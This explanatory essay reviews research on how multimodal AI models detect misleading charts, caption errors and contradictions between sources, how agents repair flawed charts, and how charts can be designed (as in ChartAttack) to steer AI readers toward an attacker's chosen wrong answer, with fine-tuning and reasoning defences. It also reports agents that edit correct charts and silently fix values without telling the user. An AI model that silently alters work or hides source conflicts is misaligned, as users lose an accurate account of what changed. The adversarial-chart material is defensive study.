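Suppose a manager gives a model a spreadsheet that lists March sales of 40 machines and a slide with a chart that wrongly shows 60. If the model misreads the spreadsheet and answers 45, the manager can catch the error by checking either source. But if it answers 60, a manager who checks the slide will find the same number there and trust the wrong answer more.

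The manager may also be the only person who can settle the question, perhaps because they know that the slide predates a correction. The model can't work that out from the two inputs, so if it silently picks one, it does so without the information needed to decide between them.

A model can answer correctly without reporting that the chart contradicts the data. It would get full marks on an accuracy test, but the chart would stay uncorrected and could mislead the next reader.

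### Recognizing a badly designed chart

The largest test of this ability on real charts is Misviz, a collection of 2,604 charts from the web, introduced in *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025). Most of the misleading charts came from earlier research collections and an online forum for ugly charts, and the sound ones came from a forum for good charts. About 69% of the charts have at least one of 12 types of misleading feature. The most common, found in 32% of the charts, is a mismatch between the printed values and the sizes of the shapes that represent them.

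The prompt defines all 12 misleaders and asks the model which of them apply. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts wrongly flagged | Misleaders named exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 39% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 90.1% | 31% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 59% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.9% | 75% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 59.4% | 41% | 28.5% |

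GPT-4.1 wrongly flags about 39% of sound charts as misleading, a rate the paper does not report but which can be calculated from its other figures. Of every 100 charts, 69 are misleading, and GPT-4.1 flags 65 of those. Its precision, the share of flagged charts that are misleading, is 84.5%, so it flags about 77 charts in all. The other 12 are false alarms among the 31 sound charts.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B flags almost every chart as misleading, so it catches almost all of the charts that are. However, it correctly names the misleading features in only about one case in 20. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

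Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on the real charts. In 14, the model misapplied a definition, for instance by calling a chart with several lines a dual-axis chart. In 10 others, it misjudged the sizes of bars or slices, which it needs to compare with the printed values. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier.

They also wrote a linter, a simple program that checks a chart's axes against fixed rules. On computer-generated charts with known axis values, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 52.2% of the misleading charts, partly because its rules cover just six of the 12 misleaders. On real charts, where another model first had to extract the axes from the image, it caught 20.4%. A linter can therefore give dependable warnings about a few common flaws without a language model, but only to someone who has the plotting code.

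A model can still answer incorrectly when the prompt warns it about a flaw in the chart. Such warnings barely helped the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested earlier.

### When the caption is the problem

A well-designed chart can still mislead if its caption states the wrong conclusion. In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues built a test of 3,015 chart-caption pairs to separate errors in chart design from errors in captions. Only the caption misleads in 793 pairs, only the chart in 1,110, both in 501, and neither in 611. One caption describes a brief rise in South African vaccinations as a sign that herd immunity is near.

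Each model checked every chart-caption pair twice, once for seven kinds of reasoning error in the caption and once for seven kinds of design error in the chart, and could answer "None" each time. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of errors found. A score of 1 means perfect detection.

| Model | F1, only the caption misleads | F1, only the chart misleads | Clean pairs wrongly flagged |
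|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.69 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 27% |

All the models did better when the flaw was in the chart. They were best at detecting errors with a recognizable form. GPT-5 scored 0.89 on dual axes and 0.68 on captions that infer a cause from a correlation, which often contain telltale words. It scored only 0.15 on inverted axes, the misleader that did the most harm in VisDeception.

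The category closest to a source conflict is a caption that misstates what its chart shows, and no model scored above 0.10 on it. These scores are hard to interpret because only about 26 of the 3,015 pairs have this error. A model that caught all 26 but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would still score only 0.15. The low scores could therefore come from missed errors, false alarms or both.

The false-alarm rates are very high, but a single wrong label out of 14 is enough to count as a false alarm, and some labels, such as "unclear encoding", are matters of judgement. The prompt also tells the model that people use such errors to spread misinformation, which may encourage it to find some.

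### What constant flagging would cost

Misviz contains a far higher proportion of misleading charts than most people would see at work. If only 50 of 1,000 charts were misleading, GPT-4.1 would flag 47 of them and about 370 of the 950 sound ones, based on its Misviz rates. Only 11% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 84.5% in the benchmark, even though it would flag each kind of chart at the same rate.

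Whether that is acceptable depends on what is at stake. If checking a warning takes two minutes and a missed misleading chart wastes an hour, checking all 417 warnings takes about 14 hours and saves 47. A warning is then worth checking if it has more than a one in 30 chance of being right.

That assumes people keep checking. With about eight false alarms for every real problem, many would probably start to ignore the warnings, including the real ones. This is one reason Lalai and colleagues advise against using current models as standalone detectors.

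A warning that two inputs disagree may be easier to check than a warning about the chart's design. A reader can confirm "The table has 40 for March and the chart shows 60" in a few seconds, but has to think about whether an axis range is inappropriate.

### Contradictions in scientific papers

Real documents contain many such disagreements. In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers had pointed out at least one inconsistency between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In one paper, a figure and the text define the same reward function differently.

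The benchmark contains 384 inconsistencies that were found by searching 18,009 reviews of rejected or withdrawn papers and then confirmed by hand. The main task is multiple choice, with four options and the question "What is the inconsistency in these parts of a scientific paper?" The model is therefore told that an inconsistency exists and only has to recognize it among the options.

Even so, the best models made many mistakes, especially when they had more of the paper to search:

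| Model | Conflicting parts only | Whole pages | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.8% | 45.8% | 40.9% |

Part of the drop may come from poor legibility, because the models received the whole paper as five images, each with several pages side by side.

The wording of the answer options strongly affected scores. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, while random guessing would score 25%. The correct option apparently differed from the false ones in length or phrasing. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform structured format, which cut this figure to 34.0%. The scores in the table use that format.

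A small comparison with eight researchers shows how misleading the original wording could be. With the options in ordinary sentences, the researchers chose correctly 27.5% of the time without the paper and 65.0% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to beat them, scoring 70.1% without the paper and 83.8% with it. With structured options, the model scored 37.3% without the paper and 37.8% with it, so on this small sample, having the whole paper gave it almost no advantage.

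### Reviewing a paper without a hint

Outside a benchmark, nobody tells the model that two parts of a document disagree. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 31 papers from PRISMM-Bench. They asked six models to read each complete paper and write a critical review, and instructed them not to assume that the paper contained an error.

In one of the papers, a caption lists three setups, the third with text input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into the third. The paper doesn't mention the mismatch, so a reviewer has to compare the diagram with the caption to find it.

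Zhang and colleagues scored each of 1,445 reviews on whether it mentioned the figure, raised a concern about it, and diagnosed the contradiction. A review that met a later criterion also counts as meeting the earlier ones.

| Outcome | Reviews that got at least this far | Reviews that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the flawed figure | 100% | 39.4% |
| Mentions the figure | 60.6% | 34.2% |
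| Raises a concern about it | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| Diagnoses the contradiction | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Most of the reviews discussed the flawed figure, but when a paper had a comparable figure or table nearby, the models mentioned that one almost as often (53.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% for the flawed one). A fluent discussion of a figure is therefore poor evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

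Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 successful reviews, and 15.3% of its own reviews were successful. GPT-5.4 mentioned the flawed figure in 75.5% of its reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in 0.8%.

Even these low rates may be too high. Two language models decided which diagnoses to accept, and when two of the researchers checked 19 accepted cases, only 10 were confirmed by both.

### How much naming the figure helps

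In a second run, Zhang and colleagues added one piece of help at a time. Naming the flawed figure in the prompt, without suggesting that anything was wrong with it, raised the rate of accepted diagnoses from 4.3% to 20.4%. Telling the models to check every figure and table for contradictions raised it only to 7.0%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The gain from naming the figure varied by model:

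| Model | No help | Figure named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on only 31 reviews. The GPT models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, served only as graders.

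Choosing what to check is evidently a large part of the difficulty, and the models were also bad at it. When Zhang and colleagues had them pick the three figures or tables most central to the paper's claims and then check those, the flawed one was among the three in only 34% of runs, and the diagnosis rate was 4.8%. A list of the figures most likely to contain errors might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

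Even when the prompt named the figure, models missed the contradiction in about four in five reviews. In many of these reviews, they criticized the right part of the figure but described a different problem.

Two other models read the reviews without knowing the right answer and judged whether each one claimed that two parts of the paper contradicted each other. Their verdicts can be set beside the accepted diagnoses:

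| Input | Claims some contradiction | Diagnoses the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 22.6% | 4.3% |
| Whole paper, figure named | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Whole paper, figure named, question about consistency | 53.8% | 17.2% |
| Text only, no figures | 36.0% | 2.2% |

When asked whether the named figure was consistent with the rest of the paper, the models claimed more contradictions but did not find the known one more often. Models that could not see the figures also claimed more contradictions than models that could. Some of these claims may be true, since a paper can have more than one inconsistency. In the first run, however, a human check of reviews that criticized the wrong element found very few that described another real contradiction.

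Simply telling a model to look for conflicts may therefore produce more warnings without making them more accurate.

### How a test that announces the conflict overstates performance

An invented example shows how much asking a model to compare its sources can matter. Suppose people give a model 1,000 prompts that each contain a chart and a table, and the two disagree in 100 of them. When the model compares them, it finds 80% of the real conflicts and wrongly reports a conflict in 10% of the consistent pairs. But it compares them only a fifth of the time unless someone asks it to.

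| | Announced test | Ordinary use | Told to compare every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a conflict | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflicts it correctly reports | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| Prompts without a conflict | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Conflicts it wrongly reports | 0 | 18 | 90 |

The model scores 80% when it is tested only on the 100 conflicts and told that each one is a conflict. In ordinary use, the same model reports 16 of the 100, and more than half of its 34 warnings are wrong. The first test could not measure these false warnings because it contained no consistent pairs.

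Telling the model to compare the sources every time restores all 80 correct reports but also produces 90 false ones. A realistic test therefore needs prompts that don't mention a conflict and a large share of inputs whose sources agree.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

A model that has compared its inputs may still answer without mentioning that they conflict. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models acknowledge a conflict without being asked. Each of their 8,000 prompts contains an image, a sound recording and a sentence that support different answers. A prompt might combine a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and a sentence about a bird, then ask which animal is involved. None of the three is more trustworthy than the others, so the appropriate response is to point out the conflict.

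The questions are open-ended because a multiple-choice option such as "the inputs disagree" would suggest that answer. The image is either a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the recording is either a natural sound or a spoken sentence.

All five models acknowledged conflicts most often when the image and the recording both contained sentences:

| Model | Responses that acknowledge the conflict or take no side |
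|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 1.5% |

The rate was below 10% in most of the other conditions. These figures overstate explicit reporting, because they include responses that describe all three inputs without reaching a conclusion or saying that they conflict. Most of the remaining answers followed the image.

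The contrast between photographs and sentences was largest for Qwen2.5-Omni. Averaged over all six orders of the inputs, it acknowledged the conflict or took no side in 55.7% of responses when everything was in words, but in 8.6% when it had a photograph and a natural sound. A contradiction may be easier to recognize when all three claims are written as sentences. A chart combines drawn shapes with printed words and numbers, so it isn't clear which result would apply to charts.

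Three of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, reasoned at length before answering. Piao and colleagues removed this reasoning and graded only the final answer, which is usually all a user reads. Some of the models may therefore have noticed the conflict while reasoning but not mentioned it in the answer. Grading the reasoning separately would show how often this happens.

Piao and colleagues also tried to make Gemma 4 rely less on the image. At each step, their method computes the model's scores for the next token twice, once from all the inputs and once from only the recording and question, then shifts the choice towards the second set of scores. When the image and recording contained sentences, this raised the share of responses that acknowledged the conflict or took no side from 7.2% to 38.6%.

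After the adjustment, the model's score on a general test of images, sound and text fell only slightly, from 38.4% to 37.4%. But the paper does not report how often the adjusted model claims a conflict when its inputs agree, so the method might also cause false alarms.

### Agents that check a chart against its data

An agent with access to the data and the plotting code can also repair the chart. *VisAudit* tests this with 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones. The agent receives the chart, its plotting code, the source table and a written summary of what the chart should show. It can edit and run the code, look at the result and decide when to stop.

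The researchers altered the code behind correct charts to introduce one, two or three flaws, such as a changed value, two swapped data series or the wrong title. The table and summary stayed correct, so the chart usually contradicts at least one of them.

The agents worked under three conditions: with a description of the flaws, without one, and with correct charts mixed in so that they could not assume any given chart was flawed. A repair counts as complete only if it restores everything the flaws changed. The last column gives the share of correct charts that the agent left unchanged.

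| Model | Flaws described | Flaws not described | Flawed charts in the mixed set | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1% | 45.6% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 30.8% | 32.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.2% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 39.7% | 35.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7% | 36.8% | 41.1% | 32.7% |
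| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1% | 25.1% | 26.4% | 33.0% |

Describing the flaws helped every model and doubled the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B. These agents could often fix a problem they would not have found themselves. As with reviews of scientific papers, a test that points out the flaw makes the models look much more useful than they would be on their own.

The agents also edited many correct charts. Even Qwen3-VL-235B, which had the lowest rate, edited the code of 28% of them, and Mistral Large 3 edited 67%. Some of these edits may have been harmless.

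Agents that found one flaw often missed the others. Without a description, Gemini 3.8 Flash fully repaired 60.5% of charts with one flaw and 39.7% of those with three. Allowing more steps didn't help much. Gemma 4 completed 39.3% of repairs with a limit of 10 steps and 39.7% with no limit.

The flaw most like a mismatched chart is a plotted value that differs from the table. On 40 charts with only this flaw, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 70.0% of cases when the prompt described the flaw and 55.0% when it didn't. For wrong titles, which an agent can spot by reading, it succeeded in 92.5% of cases either way.

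Removing the source table lowered Gemma 4's rate of complete repairs only from 39.7% to 38.8% and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 27.7% to 24.5%. Removing the written summary instead lowered the rates to 13.1% and 9.4%. The agents seem to have relied mainly on the summary to find out what was wrong, even though they had the data. But the summary contains information that the table lacks, such as the intended colours and chart type, and it may repeat some of the values. Results for each kind of flaw would show whether the agents used the table to check the plotted numbers.

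If the error is in the table, an agent that trusts the table will change a correct chart to match bad data. Stopping to ask the user which source to trust would be safer, but *VisAudit* gives no credit for this because its tables and summaries are always correct.

The benchmark also scores the finished chart, not what the agent tells the user. An agent can therefore succeed by silently correcting a value, and the user may never learn that the earlier chart was wrong, even if colleagues have already used it.

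## Charts made to force a chosen wrong answer, and training against them

The agents in *VisAudit* could compare a flawed chart with its source table. That comparison reveals no errors if every plotted value is correct and only the design misleads. Many misleading designs are probably careless, but someone could also choose a wrong conclusion and then look for a design that leads readers to it.

Suppose a company received 200 complaints last year and 260 this year, and its managers want investors to think complaints fell. They could plot both numbers correctly on a line chart with an inverted vertical axis, so that the line goes down. An auditor who checked the plotted values against the company's records would find nothing wrong unless they also noticed that the axis was inverted.

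Anyone who makes charts for others could design one to force a chosen wrong answer, without access to the model that reads it. This could be a company reporting to investors, a political campaign, or a seller whose product page an AI agent will read. Some other attacks search for changes to a document's image that make a particular model give a chosen answer. In one test in *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), such an attack succeeded almost every time against the model Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time against another model, Donut. A misleading design depends less on which model reads the chart, and it can mislead people too.

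### Generating misleading charts automatically

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can make such charts. Its system receives a chart's data and formatting, a question about the chart and the correct answer. It keeps the data the same but changes the design, and returns the new design with the wrong answer it should produce (the attacker's target). The system works on bar and line charts and chooses from 11 misleading design techniques, called misleaders, such as inverted axes, 3D effects and unsuitable stacking.

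The researchers also built AttackViz, a dataset of 18,200 instances that links each correct chart to one or more misleading versions. The data and questions come from the existing collections PlotQA, ChartQA and ChartX. Three models answered every question with both versions of the chart. An instance stayed in the dataset only if most of the models were right with the correct chart and wrong with the misleading one, and if their wrong answers agreed.

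This filter removed most of the candidates, keeping 17.9% of 139,095 on PlotQA. The misleading designs lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0% among all the candidates, but from 84.3% to 13.2% among those kept. AttackViz therefore contains distortions that worked, and it doesn't show how often a typical distortion works. Before filtering, truncated axes had no effect on average accuracy.

To test the attack, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues had their system make new misleading charts for the test questions. They then gave both versions of each chart to 19 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 points on PlotQA and 11.9 points on the other two collections, revised from the 19.6 and 14.9 points the team first reported in January 2026. These losses may still be larger than they would be on arbitrary questions, because the test questions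 had passed the same filter.

The attack transferred well between models. All 19 lost accuracy on PlotQA, by 4.4 to 26.6 points, although the filtering used no models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Ovis, LLaVA or Llama families. Stronger models often lost more. The smallest InternVL-3.5 model lost 15.8 points and the largest lost 26.6. The largest model had more correct answers to lose, so its bigger drop doesn't mean it was easier to fool.

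### Counting the answers that hit the target

A targeted success rate counts only the answers that match the one the attacker wanted. Accuracy falls with any wrong answer, including ones that don't help the attacker. In the earlier example, the managers gain nothing if the investors' model wrongly reports that complaints stayed flat.

In this invented example, a model answers eight questions, each with a faithful chart and then with a misleading one.

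| Question | Correct answer | Target | Answer with faithful chart | Answer with misleading chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 71 |
| 4 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 55 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 7 | 65 | 90 | 50 | 65 |
| 8 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 22 |

The model gets five answers right with the faithful charts and three with the misleading ones, a drop of 25 percentage points. Two of the five originally correct answers change to the target, so the targeted success rate is 2 / 5 = 40%. If we count only the three new errors (questions 1 to 3), the rate is 2 / 3 = 67%.

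If the model had answered 33 and 12 to the first two questions, it would still have lost 25 points, but the targeted success rate would have been zero. The rate is most informative when a question has many possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question every wrong answer is the targeted one.

### Did the wrong answers hit the target?

The average results for the 19 models are mixed:

| | PlotQA | ChartQA | ChartX |
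|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy, in points | 17.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Originally correct answers that moved to the target | 11.2% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Originally wrong answers that moved to the target | 1.7% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| New errors that hit the target | 29.5% | 11.3% | 19.6% |

Answers that were correct before the attack changed to the target answer far more often than answers that were already wrong. This suggests that the models didn't reach the target by chance, although they may also have been unable to read the charts at all for the questions they first got wrong. The last row shows that most new errors were answers other than the target, even on PlotQA, so the attack disrupted many more answers than it steered to the target.

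The ChartQA figures also seem inconsistent. If 11.7% of the originally correct answers had moved to the target, and these made up only 11.3% of the new errors, there would be more new errors than originally correct answers. The scoring rule may explain this. A number counts as matching an answer if it is within 5% of it, so when the correct answer is 100 and the target is 108, a reply of 104 matches both. An audit of AttackViz's labels found that 4.6% of the ChartQA targets were within 5% of the correct answer and another 20.9% were within 10%. On PlotQA these shares were 0.7% and 3.3%, so the PlotQA results are probably more reliable.

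The two measures can also rank misleaders differently. These are the PlotQA results for eight of them:

| Misleader | Loss of accuracy, in points | Correct answers that moved to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable stacking | 41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D effects | 30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 | 15.6% |
| Drawn sizes that don't match the labels | 18.8 | 9.6% |
| Unsuitable logarithmic scale | 18.8 | 6.9% |
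| Unsuitable line chart | 9.0 | 6.5% |
| Dual axis | 1.4 | 10.9% |
| Poor colour scheme | −0.4 | 1.2% |

3D effects reduced the models' accuracy more than inverted axes did, but produced the chosen wrong answer less often. An inverted axis suggests a particular misreading, while a 3D chart makes the values hard to read in general. On ChartQA, 3D effects cut accuracy by 55.1 points but changed only 4.2% of the correct answers to the chosen wrong answer.

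An attack's effect also depends on the questions. A logarithmic scale lowered accuracy on PlotQA's value-reading questions by 60.2 points, compared with 7.5 on ChartQA's. The PlotQA questions often require the model to estimate an amount from the height of a bar. Many of the ChartQA questions ask which month or company has the highest value, and a logarithmic scale doesn't change the order.

ChartAttack's choice of misleaders lowered accuracy only slightly more than random choice did. InternVL-3.5-14B lost 25.3 points on ChartAttack's charts and 22.7 points on charts where a program applied the same number of misleaders at random. The comparison doesn't cover targeted success, because the random charts had no target. Scoring them against ChartAttack's targets would have shown how much the system's choices helped steer the answers.

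### The effect on people

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues also tested 48 people, split into two equal groups. Both groups first answered 25 questions about correct charts and scored about the same (85.2% and 88.3%). On the next 30 questions, the group that still had correct charts got 88.3% right, while the group that now had ChartAttack's charts got 71.9%.

The first group gave about 7.5 right answers for every wrong one, and the second group about 2.6. After adjusting for education, accuracy in the first round, and the types of chart and misleader, the researchers estimate that the misleading charts lowered the odds of a right answer by 73%. The 16.4-point drop in accuracy is close to the models' average drop on PlotQA. The study reports only whether people were right, not how often they gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

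One defence would be to stop models from making these charts. The researchers gave their system an instruction that forbade misleading designs and described the examples in the prompt as attacks. In all three settings, the success rate was the same with and without the instruction (98.8%, 90.1% and 72.7%). The model that reads the chart therefore has to handle misleading designs itself.

### Fine-tuning on the attacks

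Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on AttackViz. They compressed its weights to four bits each and trained only small added components, which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training.

On the PlotQA test set, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 52.2%. These figures must include faithful charts, because the overall gain of 10.5 points is smaller than the gain for any misleader, which was at least 11.7 points. The largest gains were for unsuitable axis ranges (from 13.9% to 62.7%) and truncated axes (from 25.8% to 68.9%).

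The results for faithful charts and other collections were much worse. The last column shows the average change across the misleaders, weighted equally.

| Test charts | Faithful charts, before | Faithful charts, after | Average change on misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 76.6% | 65.8% | +21.5 points |
| ChartQA | 91.8% | 80.1% | −1.2 points |
| ChartX | 94.5% | 70.6% | −13.7 points |

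On PlotQA, the training improves overall accuracy if more than about a third of the charts are misleading (10.9 / (10.9 + 21.5)). On ChartX, it made the model worse at both misleading and ordinary charts. Accuracy on truncated axes fell from 66.7% to 44.4%, although the training had raised it by 43 points on PlotQA. The model can't have learned a general rule for reading axes, because some of that gain would have carried over to ChartX. It probably learned something about how PlotQA usually pairs charts with questions.

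Training on charts can transfer poorly even when none of the charts are misleading. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on 448 difficult questions about ordinary charts, then tested it on two other collections. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 35.2% to 32.9% on one (a difference that could be due to chance) and from 36.4% to 34.7% on the other. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised accuracy to 39.1% and 40.3%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts reach the correct answer, raised it to 41.1% and 40.6%.

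Some of the damage on faithful charts may therefore come from the training method rather than the misleading examples. But reinforcement learning may not fix everything, since on another test it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on logarithmic scales and changes of scale, which resemble some of the misleaders in AttackViz.

### Misleading ChartQA and its reasoning method

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* introduces Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark that measures targeted errors in another way. Its 3,026 multiple-choice questions cover 21 misleaders and ten chart types. Experts wrote the first questions, GPT-4o produced variations on them, and people checked the results. Each question has one wrong option labeled as the answer the misleader suggests, so an error can count as either "misled" or "other".

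In the paper's first version, 16 models chose the misleader's answer 34.4% of the time on average, more than the 25.4% expected from random guessing. They chose another wrong answer 30.6% of the time, well below the 49.2% expected from guessing, which is higher because there are usually two other wrong options. The version presented at a conference in November 2025 covers 24 models. On charts with axes that run in an unusual direction, these models chose the misleader's answer 63.0% of the time and another wrong answer 11.6% of the time.

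The paper also proposes a reasoning method that needs no training. A model checks the chart against a list of misleaders and gives the coordinates of any suspicious part. A script draws boxes around these parts. A second model then answers the question using the original chart, the marked copy and the first model's explanations.

The method helped some models but not others. OpenAI's o1 improved from 34.4% to 42.7%, while DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny fell from 30.9% to 22.4%. The average over the 16 models rose only from 35.0% to 36.8%. In the two best systems, about 70% of the remaining failures began with a box in the wrong place. In other failures, the model found the flaw but didn't correct for it. For example, it noticed that the bars were out of order but didn't reorder them before judging the trend.

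Without faithful charts, the benchmark can't show whether the checklist leads models to doubt good ones.

### Two paths and a penalty for the trap

*Navigating the Mirage* trains a model to resolve contradictions between a chart's appearance and its numbers. The model combines the system's two paths (the visual check for flaws and the extracted text) in five steps. It restates the flaw, matches the numbers to the question, names the type of misleader, decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and explains why the answer that the misleader leads to (the "trap") is wrong. Its instructions are to trust values printed on the bars or lines more than values inferred from the axis.

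Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3-VL-32B writes 5,238 worked solutions to 2,619 training questions from Misleading ChartQA. It receives the true data and the trap answer, but its reasoning may use only what is visible in the chart. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B learns to imitate these solutions.

The second stage uses a kind of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. The advantage of answer *i* is

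*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A correct answer receives a reward of +1, and the wrong answer the chart was designed to produce receives −2. There are smaller rewards for getting the order of the numbers right, identifying the contradiction and following the required format.

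The penalty pushes the model away from the trap in particular. Suppose a group has only four answers, of which two are correct, one is the trap and one is another error that earns 0. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the advantages are +0.82 for each correct answer, −1.63 for the trap and 0 for the other error. If both errors had earned 0, each would have had an advantage of −1, so in this group the penalty also removes the push away from the other error.

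The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 305 test questions fit this:

| Stage | Correct | Misled by the chart | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45.6% | 40.0% | 14.4% |
| Two paths, no training | 60.7% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| After imitation | 68.5% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 11.1% | 14.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the chart's intended wrong answer less often, while other errors stayed about the same. The two paths account for about half of the total gain, or less if the gain is measured from the paper's other baseline, 52.1%. Imitation added 7.9 points, and reinforcement learning added 5.9 points, or 18 questions.

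Other tests removed parts of the untrained system. When the model had the enlarged crops but not the extracted text, it was misled as often as without the crops (27.2%), though its other errors fell from 20.7% to 15.4%. Evidently, being able to read the axis labels wasn't enough to keep the model from being misled by the chart's shapes.

The trained system beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 70.5% on its own. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the tool that extracts text for the small model runs on GPT-4o. The trained system may also benefit from test questions that resemble its training questions. GPT-4o produced variations on the same expert questions for the whole benchmark, and if a question and its variations were divided between the training and test sets, the test would be easier than one with new material.

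A second test used 110 charts from earlier studies. The model alone scored 35.5% and the trained system 64.5%, and the share of misled answers fell from 31.8% to 8.2%. This is good evidence that the training carries over to other charts, though the two collections are not fully independent, because some of the 110 charts come from *CALVI*, the test for human readers, which the experts also consulted when they wrote the first questions for Misleading ChartQA. The untrained system scored 47.5%, but that score appears to cover only 99 of the charts, so it is uncertain how much the training alone contributed.

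### Comparing the defences

The defences differ in the models and questions behind their results, so the figures below don't give a strict ranking.

| Defence | Change on misleading charts | Change on faithful charts | Misleaders left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AttackViz | +21.5 points on PlotQA, −1.2 on ChartQA, −13.7 on ChartX | −10.9 to −23.9 points | Not tested |
| Checklist and marked regions | +1.8 points on average | Not tested | No training |
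| Two paths, no training | +15.1 points | Not compared with the same model | No training |
| Two paths, trained | +28.9 points, and +29.1 on the second test | Not tested | Not tested |

The trained two-path system has the largest gain, but its effect on faithful charts is unknown. *Navigating the Mirage* reports that the untrained system scored 94.3% on 122 ordinary charts, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a model built for charts. But ChartMoE is a different model, so measuring whether the defence lowers accuracy on faithful charts would require comparing Qwen3-VL-8B with and without it, both before and after training. A loss would not be surprising, since the table-only correction from Tonglet and colleagues and the fine-tuning on AttackViz both lowered accuracy on such charts.

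The last column matters especially for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows how a model was trained can look for a misleader the training left out. AttackViz's training set includes all 11 misleaders used in its tests. The fine-tuned model failed even on familiar misleaders when the charts came from another collection, so it would probably fail on unfamiliar ones too. The two-path system also relies on a list of known misleaders when it examines the picture.

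Researchers could check this by training a model on 10 of the 11 misleaders, testing it on the remaining one and repeating this for each misleader, with faithful charts in every test. They could also use VisDeception, the paired benchmark from Mahbub and colleagues, to test models trained on AttackViz. VisDeception includes maps, bubble charts and altered aspect ratios, which AttackViz does not.
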